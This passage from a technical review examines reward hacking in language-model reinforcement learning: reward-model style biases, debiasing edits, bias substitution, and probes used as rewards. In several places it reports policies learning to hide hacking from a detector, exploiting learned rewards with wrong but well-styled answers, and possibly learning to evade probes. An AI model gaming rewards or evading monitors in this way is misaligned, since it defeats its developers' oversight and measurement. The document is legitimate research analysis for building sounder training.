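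Monitoring results should stay out of the reward. Deng and colleagues note that when developers add a hacking detector to the reward, the policy can learn to hide hacking from the detector, and developers can then no longer use it to measure hacking. After stopping training, developers would naturally return to the checkpoint with the highest verified accuracy. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually a little too high, so they need to measure that checkpoint's accuracy again on new prompts.

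## Reducing the reward for style and limiting what the proxy controls

A developer who finds that a reward model favours a style can change the reward model's training data, adjust its scores, or limit how much those scores influence the policy's training. All three can help, but removing the reward for one style may lead the policy to exploit another, and the usual tests of a reward model can miss this.

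### Balancing styles in the data

The simplest change is to weight the training examples so that style no longer predicts correctness. In the earlier example of 100 sums, 66 solutions fit the pattern (right with the stock phrasing, or wrong without it) and 34 went against it. If each of the 66 gets a weight of 0.76 and each of the 34 a weight of 1.47, all four combinations count equally, and the classifier's ideal weight on the phrasing falls from 1.33 to zero. The weighted data are equivalent to about 90 unweighted solutions, but they would be equivalent to only 36 if 10 solutions in 100 went against the pattern.

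Weighting all the prompts together can overcorrect. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, style and correctness were independent within each group, but both were more common on easy prompts. If the developer weights the combined data until the association disappears, a negative association appears within each group. A reward model that can distinguish easy prompts from hard ones would then give the style a weight of −1.49. The developer should therefore balance answers to the same prompt. Even then, balancing can remove useful information along with the bias. This may have happened when Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT by length and the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance.

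A more thorough method is to write every solution in both styles and give both versions the same label. The proportion of correct answers is then the same in both styles, whatever other evidence the classifier uses. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest two similar methods for their probe but did not test them. One is to rewrite right and wrong solutions in the same neutral prose, and the other is to balance the four combinations of style and correctness.

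Rewriting is harder for a probe like theirs, because its label records whether the answer that follows the reasoning is correct. The model may give a different answer after rewritten reasoning, so the developer would have to let it continue from the new text and check the new answer. The rewritten text may also produce activations unlike those of the policy's own writing, so the developer would also need to recheck the probe's AUROC on ordinary rollouts.

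*RRM* took another approach in 2024 and added training pairs containing responses to other prompts. It labeled a response to the right prompt as better than a response to a different one, however polished, and labeled two responses to a different prompt as a tie. A general preference for bold text doesn't help a reward model judge these pairs. But it can reject an off-topic response without checking any arithmetic, so the pairs do little to teach it to recognize a well-presented wrong answer to the right question.

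### Adding wrong solutions in a good style

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, created the missing wrong solutions by corrupting good ones. They wanted to learn a reward from expert solutions alone, without a verifier. The obvious way is to train a classifier to tell expert solutions from the policy's, but such a classifier can succeed by recognising the expert's style. They therefore labelled solutions in both styles as right and as wrong:

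| | Expert's style | Policy's style |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated as right** | Expert solutions | Policy solutions with the same answer as the expert's |
| **Treated as wrong** | Expert solutions with errors inserted | Policy solutions with a different answer |

The classifier's log-odds became the reward for GRPO, and training alternated between updating the classifier and updating the policy. If the policy adopted a new style and still got answers wrong, examples of that style would enter the classifier's training data as wrong solutions, and the classifier could learn not to reward it. A reward model fitted only once cannot adjust in this way.

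The learned reward was tested in three versions, which scored every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. With the best version chosen for each combination of model and dataset, it beat imitation of the expert solutions in seven of nine cases. Choosing the best of three after seeing the results favours the method, though some of the gains are large. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8 per cent with the last-token reward, compared with 70.1 per cent for imitation.

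When every token received its own score, the same model reached only 38.4 per cent. Fanconi and colleagues also saw rewards rise without a lasting gain in accuracy, and this happened more often when they scored more tokens. They attribute the instability to the classifier's errors on individual tokens. Balanced data therefore do not prevent a policy from exploiting a learned reward.

In another test, they held style fixed by changing one number or operator in each correct solution, then looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. For the classifiers that scored every token, the largest drop came within one token of the error in 48 to 66 per cent of solutions, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. These classifiers clearly responded to content, but they had also trained on inserted errors, so they might do worse on a policy's natural mistakes.

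Adding biased examples is not always better than adding more ordinary data. When He and colleagues inserted the biases found by RewardExplainer into rejected responses, training on the new pairs gave no better results on style than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Editing the scores avoids retraining. The researchers behind *One Bias After Another* looked for a direction in a reward model's activations that corresponds to a bias, and removed it. They took pairs of responses that differed in one property, such as a short and a long correct answer to the same question, and computed

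p = (mean activation with the property − mean activation without it), scaled to length 1

They then changed each activation h, read at the last token just before the layer that outputs the score, to

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

where α sets the strength of the edit, normally 1. If the output layer multiplies h by weights w, the edit subtracts α(p · h)(w · p) from the score. This is the same as changing the output layer's weights, so it adds no cost when the reward model is used. The two-by-two test described earlier already produces suitable pairs for a reasoning style.

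Of the five reward models tested, an older one based on DeBERTa favoured long answers to GSM8K problems. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, probably because their developers had tried to remove length bias from the training data. The edit narrowed the gap in both directions.

The edit also reduced the penalty for hedging. Before the edit, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Bias towards particular answer positions fell clearly in three of the five models.

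The edits had little effect on general quality. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, and removing hedging did not change it. The paper's formal test rules out only a loss of more than five points, which is a generous margin. In best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

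A direction that carries a bias can also carry useful information. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They correlated that label with whether the reward model had picked the correct answer without labels. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At half strength, the second model kept its original correlation. Developers therefore need to find the right strength separately for each reward model.

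Sycophancy was harder to remove. The reward models preferred a user's wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 per cent of cases where they would otherwise have chosen correctly, and the edit could not reduce this without reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. The researchers also found that rewards correlate weakly with how closely a response resembles the writing of particular language models, and doubt that removing one direction would fix this. A reasoning template learned from one model's solutions could be a bias of this kind. If so, removing the direction for "step by step" might leave most of the preference for the template in place.

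### Averaging over a style feature

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) edit process reward models without deciding in advance which style to remove. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent each activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They select the features whose average activity differs most between high-scoring but mathematically wrong steps and all other steps.

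To remove a feature's influence, they set it to each of its usual values in turn, recompute the score each time, and average the results:

adjusted score = Σ P(z) · score with the feature set to z

where P(z) is how often the value z occurs in the data. In the two-by-two example, a wrong solution scored 0.20 in plain form and 0.60 in styled form. If the feature captures the style exactly and half of all solutions have it, both versions get an adjusted score of 0.40. Both versions of the correct solution get 0.875. The style no longer matters, and the correct solution leads by 0.475 in either form.

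Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores to guide beam search, which builds a solution step by step and keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions. They tested two process reward models with three policies on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations, by 0.3 to 3.6 points, with an average gain of 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K. They reported no confidence intervals, but a gain in every combination is unlikely to be due to chance.

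The results do not show that the selected features were stylistic, because the two groups of steps differ in correctness as well as in score. A feature that is active when a step contains a particular kind of error could also pass the test, and averaging over it would discard evidence that the reward model should have used. The adjustment lowered the scores of the wrong, high-scoring steps by only about 0.04 on average. As a control, adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

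Neither paper trained a policy on its edited scores, so both sets of results cover only search and best-of-n selection.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with *One Bias After Another*, argue that edits like these can redirect a policy from one spurious feature to another. They call this reward bias substitution. They compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the edited reward, and classify the edit by what happens to the true reward and to the spurious features it did not target:

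| | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward rises** | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| **True reward unchanged** | No effect | Bias substitution |
| **True reward falls** | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

The standard edit estimates how strongly the reward depends on a feature across the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses used for testing, and subtracts that dependence from the reward. On those responses, the edit makes the measured dependence on the feature exactly zero and leaves the dependence on every other listed feature unchanged. Neither result is guaranteed for the responses that a trained policy writes.

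Suppose a reward model gives one point for a long answer and one for a confident answer, and the developer removes the point for length. Both policies below initially give long answers half the time and confident answers half the time, and both train with β = 1.

| Policy's answers before training | Confident after training on the original reward | Confident after training on the edited reward |
|---|---|---|
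| Length and confidence independent | 73% | 73% |
| Long answers hedged, short ones confident | 50% | 73% |

In the second policy, the point for length had offset the point for confidence, so removing the length point made confident answers more common. If that policy's confident answers are right 40 per cent of the time and its hedged answers 60 per cent, the edit lowers accuracy from 50 to 45 per cent. The reward model and the edit are the same in both rows, so no test on a fixed set of other responses could predict the difference.

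The training algorithm can add to this effect. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. Suppose length and confidence contribute independently to the reward, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5. Removing the length contribution lowers the total standard deviation from 1.12 to 0.5, so the same difference in confidence produces an advantage more than twice as large.

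### What a fixed test set can and cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of the point about fixed test sets. For any KL coefficient, they construct four reference policies and keep everything else the same, including the reward model, the edit, the true reward and the audit distribution. Every score computed on the audit distribution is therefore identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of each response. Yet training leads to a different outcome in each case, namely successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection. A tester therefore cannot always use such a score to tell whether a bias was removed or relocated.

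The theorem shows that these cases exist, not that they are common. It also does not rule out forecasts made from the reference policy's own rollouts, such as the covariance forecast described earlier. The four cases have different reference policies, so a test on those rollouts would use different data in each case.

A companion theorem gives conditions under which a tester can tell the four outcomes apart. The tester compares responses from the policies trained on the original and edited rewards, measuring the change in true reward and in the average of every other spurious feature. The proof is short because these changes define the outcomes. The theorem assumes that both policies are well defined, that no listed feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that the features meet a technical condition linking them to the true reward. The tester must also know the true reward and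 which features are spurious.

In mathematics, a verifier can supply the true reward if the developer wants only correctness. The list of spurious features is harder to obtain. A favourable result applies only to the features on the list, and only to changes in their averages.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

In the paper's main experiment, the length-penalty run mentioned earlier, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens and ran four seeds for each of three values of λ.

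| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Only the penalty differed between the runs, so it caused the damage. The penalty would have looked successful to someone who measured only length and MMLU accuracy.

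The experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Confidence rose by 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, but shorter answers might be less accurate because they leave less room for reasoning. Adding a penalty for confident wording would help separate the two explanations, because accuracy should partly recover if confidence was the cause.

The penalty may also have targeted a bias that the reward model no longer had. *One Bias After Another* lists the same Skywork model among those that penalise long answers on GSM8K, though the model's scores still rose with length on RewardBench 2. The penalty was also strong at λ = 8, where cutting 34 tokens reduced it by 2.7 points of reward.

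Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published edits with best-of-n selection on five reward models. One edit fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this lowered the average correlation between reward and length, pooled across prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within each prompt. By that measure, the four newest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the edit. On GSM8K, the edit lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

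The other edit, the direction removal from *One Bias After Another*, still improved results for four of the five reward models. The paper reports that this edit did better than the fitted curve at reducing length bias within prompts.

### Checks for an edited reward

None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without side effects. Twelve reported a higher true reward for the resulting policy, but none of the twelve measured the full set of other features that might have changed. The paper recommends four checks:

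- Use the edited reward for best-of-n selection or a short training run, and report the change in true reward.
- Measure features that the edit did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report the overall scale of the reward before and after the edit.
- Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families.

For a reasoning style, the list of features should also include each stock phrase, the use of numbered steps, and the number of candidate answers the policy tries before choosing one. The policy trained on the edited reward should be compared with one trained on the unedited reward, since comparing it with the untrained model would mix the effects of the edit with those of training.

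An edit that shrinks all the differences between reward scores acts like a larger KL penalty. The style may then become less common even though its weight in the reward, relative to everything else, is unchanged. Rescaling the edited reward to its original spread keeps this effect from being mistaken for a reduction in that weight.

### Multiplying the probe by the verifier

The remaining option is to leave the proxy as it is and restrict its role in training. Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs collapsed when their Countdown probe was the only reward. They then tried two restricted uses of the probe and proposed a third. Both new runs started from the supervised checkpoint and lasted 100 steps.

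| Use of the probe in training | Accuracy of first answer | Mean answer blocks per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| None (verifier only) | 58.3% | 1.83 |
| Multiplied by the verifier's score | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Selects four of eight rollouts | 59.8% | 0.91 |
| Baseline for the verifier's score | Not tested | Not tested |

Neither gain in accuracy was significant when they counted only one rollout per problem, so the useful result is that neither run collapsed.

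The verifier gives 0.1 to a wrong answer that parses, so multiplying this by the probe's score gives a reward of at most 0.1. A wrong answer that the probe scores at 0.99 still receives 0.099, more than a correct answer that the probe scores at 0.05, so Yeung and Ramaswamy's claim that multiplication structurally blocks the exploit is slightly too strong. Style can also still raise an answer's reward when every answer in a group is wrong. If the probe scores four wrong answers at 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first has an advantage of 0.027 under RLOO, a tenth of its advantage with the probe alone.

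GRPO's standard form would remove even that protection, because multiplying every reward in the group by 0.1 shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor. The policy would then learn from this group almost exactly as if the probe were the only reward. Giving wrong answers zero instead of 0.1 solves both problems, but it also removes the small reward for producing a readable equation.

### Using the probe to select rollouts or as a baseline

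In the selection run, the policy wrote eight rollouts per problem, and training used only the four that the probe scored highest. The verifier still supplied the reward. If the probe picks a wrong answer because of its style, that answer gets a lower reward than any correct one among the four, so training makes it less likely. However, a correct answer in a style that the probe scores low may never be selected, and so never reinforced.

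Yeung and Ramaswamy emphasise that the policy halved its number of answer blocks, and they attribute this to the probe favouring rollouts that commit early. But the probe's input ends before the first answer block, so it cannot measure how many blocks follow. A mean of 0.91 answer blocks per rollout also implies that at least 9 per cent of rollouts contained no answer block.

Their untested proposal uses the probe as a baseline, the amount subtracted from each reward to reduce noise in training. For rollout i in a group of G,

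advantage = verifier's score for i − mean probe score of the other G − 1 rollouts

The subtracted amount does not depend on rollout i, so its effect on the update averages to zero over everything the policy might write. The policy is therefore not rewarded for raising its probe score. A poor probe would make training noisier but would not change the training objective.

This guarantee is easy to break. With the same four wrong answers, the advantages are −0.23, −0.30, −0.33 and −0.33. All are negative, but the answer with the highest probe score has the least negative one, because its own score is left out of its baseline. These differences cancel out over many groups. If the training code also subtracts the group's mean advantage, as GRPO does, they no longer cancel, and the formula becomes

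(verifier's score for i − group mean) + (probe score for i − group mean) / (G − 1)

The probe is then part of the reward, and in a group of four it has a third of the verifier's weight. A developer who tries this method should check that nothing else in the code centres the advantages within groups.

Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest that these methods become more important for tasks without a verifier. But all three need the verifier's score as all or part of the reward, so they cannot be used on such tasks without changes. Where a verifier exists, training on its score alone worked about as well.

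### Training on probes without a collapse

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report a good result from an approach that Yeung and Ramaswamy advise against. They used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims in long factual answers. One pair of probes finds claims that are probably false. In a separate context, the policy then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each claim, and another pair of probes scores its retractions and corrections. They trained all the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Using probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

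The main result is a 58 per cent reduction in false claims, only part of which comes from training the policy. Ten points come from the policy making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer as the policy writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. The figure also depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. When the corrections were not inserted, the reduction was 31 per cent, and the untrained model achieved a comparable reduction with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted.

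Training showed no sign of a collapse like the one in Countdown. The share of corrections and retractions that Gemini judged successful rose for most of the 360 training steps. The trained policy made as many factual claims per answer as before, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU. Gemini's final judgements relied on the same prompts and tools as the probes' labels, so an error common to both could go unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

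The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Countdown probe runs | *Features as Rewards* |
|---|---|---|
| Size of policy | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Model whose activations the probe reads | Copy of the policy, refreshed each round | Frozen starting model |
| Text the probe reads | One position, at the end of the reasoning | The whole correction or retraction |
| Other parts of the reward | Very small KL penalty | Multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance |
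| Length of training | 100 steps | 360 steps |
| Measure of success | Exact verifier | Gemini with web search |

Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen model and the additional constraints on the text. With the model frozen, the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing the probe's score for the same text. That removes one possible route to the Countdown collapse, but freezing cannot be enough by itself, because the Skywork and Qwen reward models in *Reward Under Attack* were separate from the policy, and the policy still learned to get high scores from them with wrong answers.

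The scores for legibility and relevance probably helped, because empty or off-topic text would have lost most of its reward. They would have been less useful in Countdown, where the failed rollouts were readable and on topic. The task may matter more than the scores. A good retraction only has to identify the doubtful claim and admit uncertainty, so the policy had an honest way to earn reward that was nearly as easy as an exploit. In Countdown, solving the problem was much harder than writing a numbered list. To stop the policy from relying on retractions, Prasad and colleagues adjusted the reward to aim for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions.

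No experiment has yet changed these factors one at a time. Prasad and colleagues say that further training might teach the policy to evade the probes. The frozen model is the easiest factor to test. Run B in Countdown could be repeated with the probe reading a fixed copy of the outcome checkpoint. If accuracy still collapsed, the refreshed copy could not be the main reason the two experiments ended so differently.
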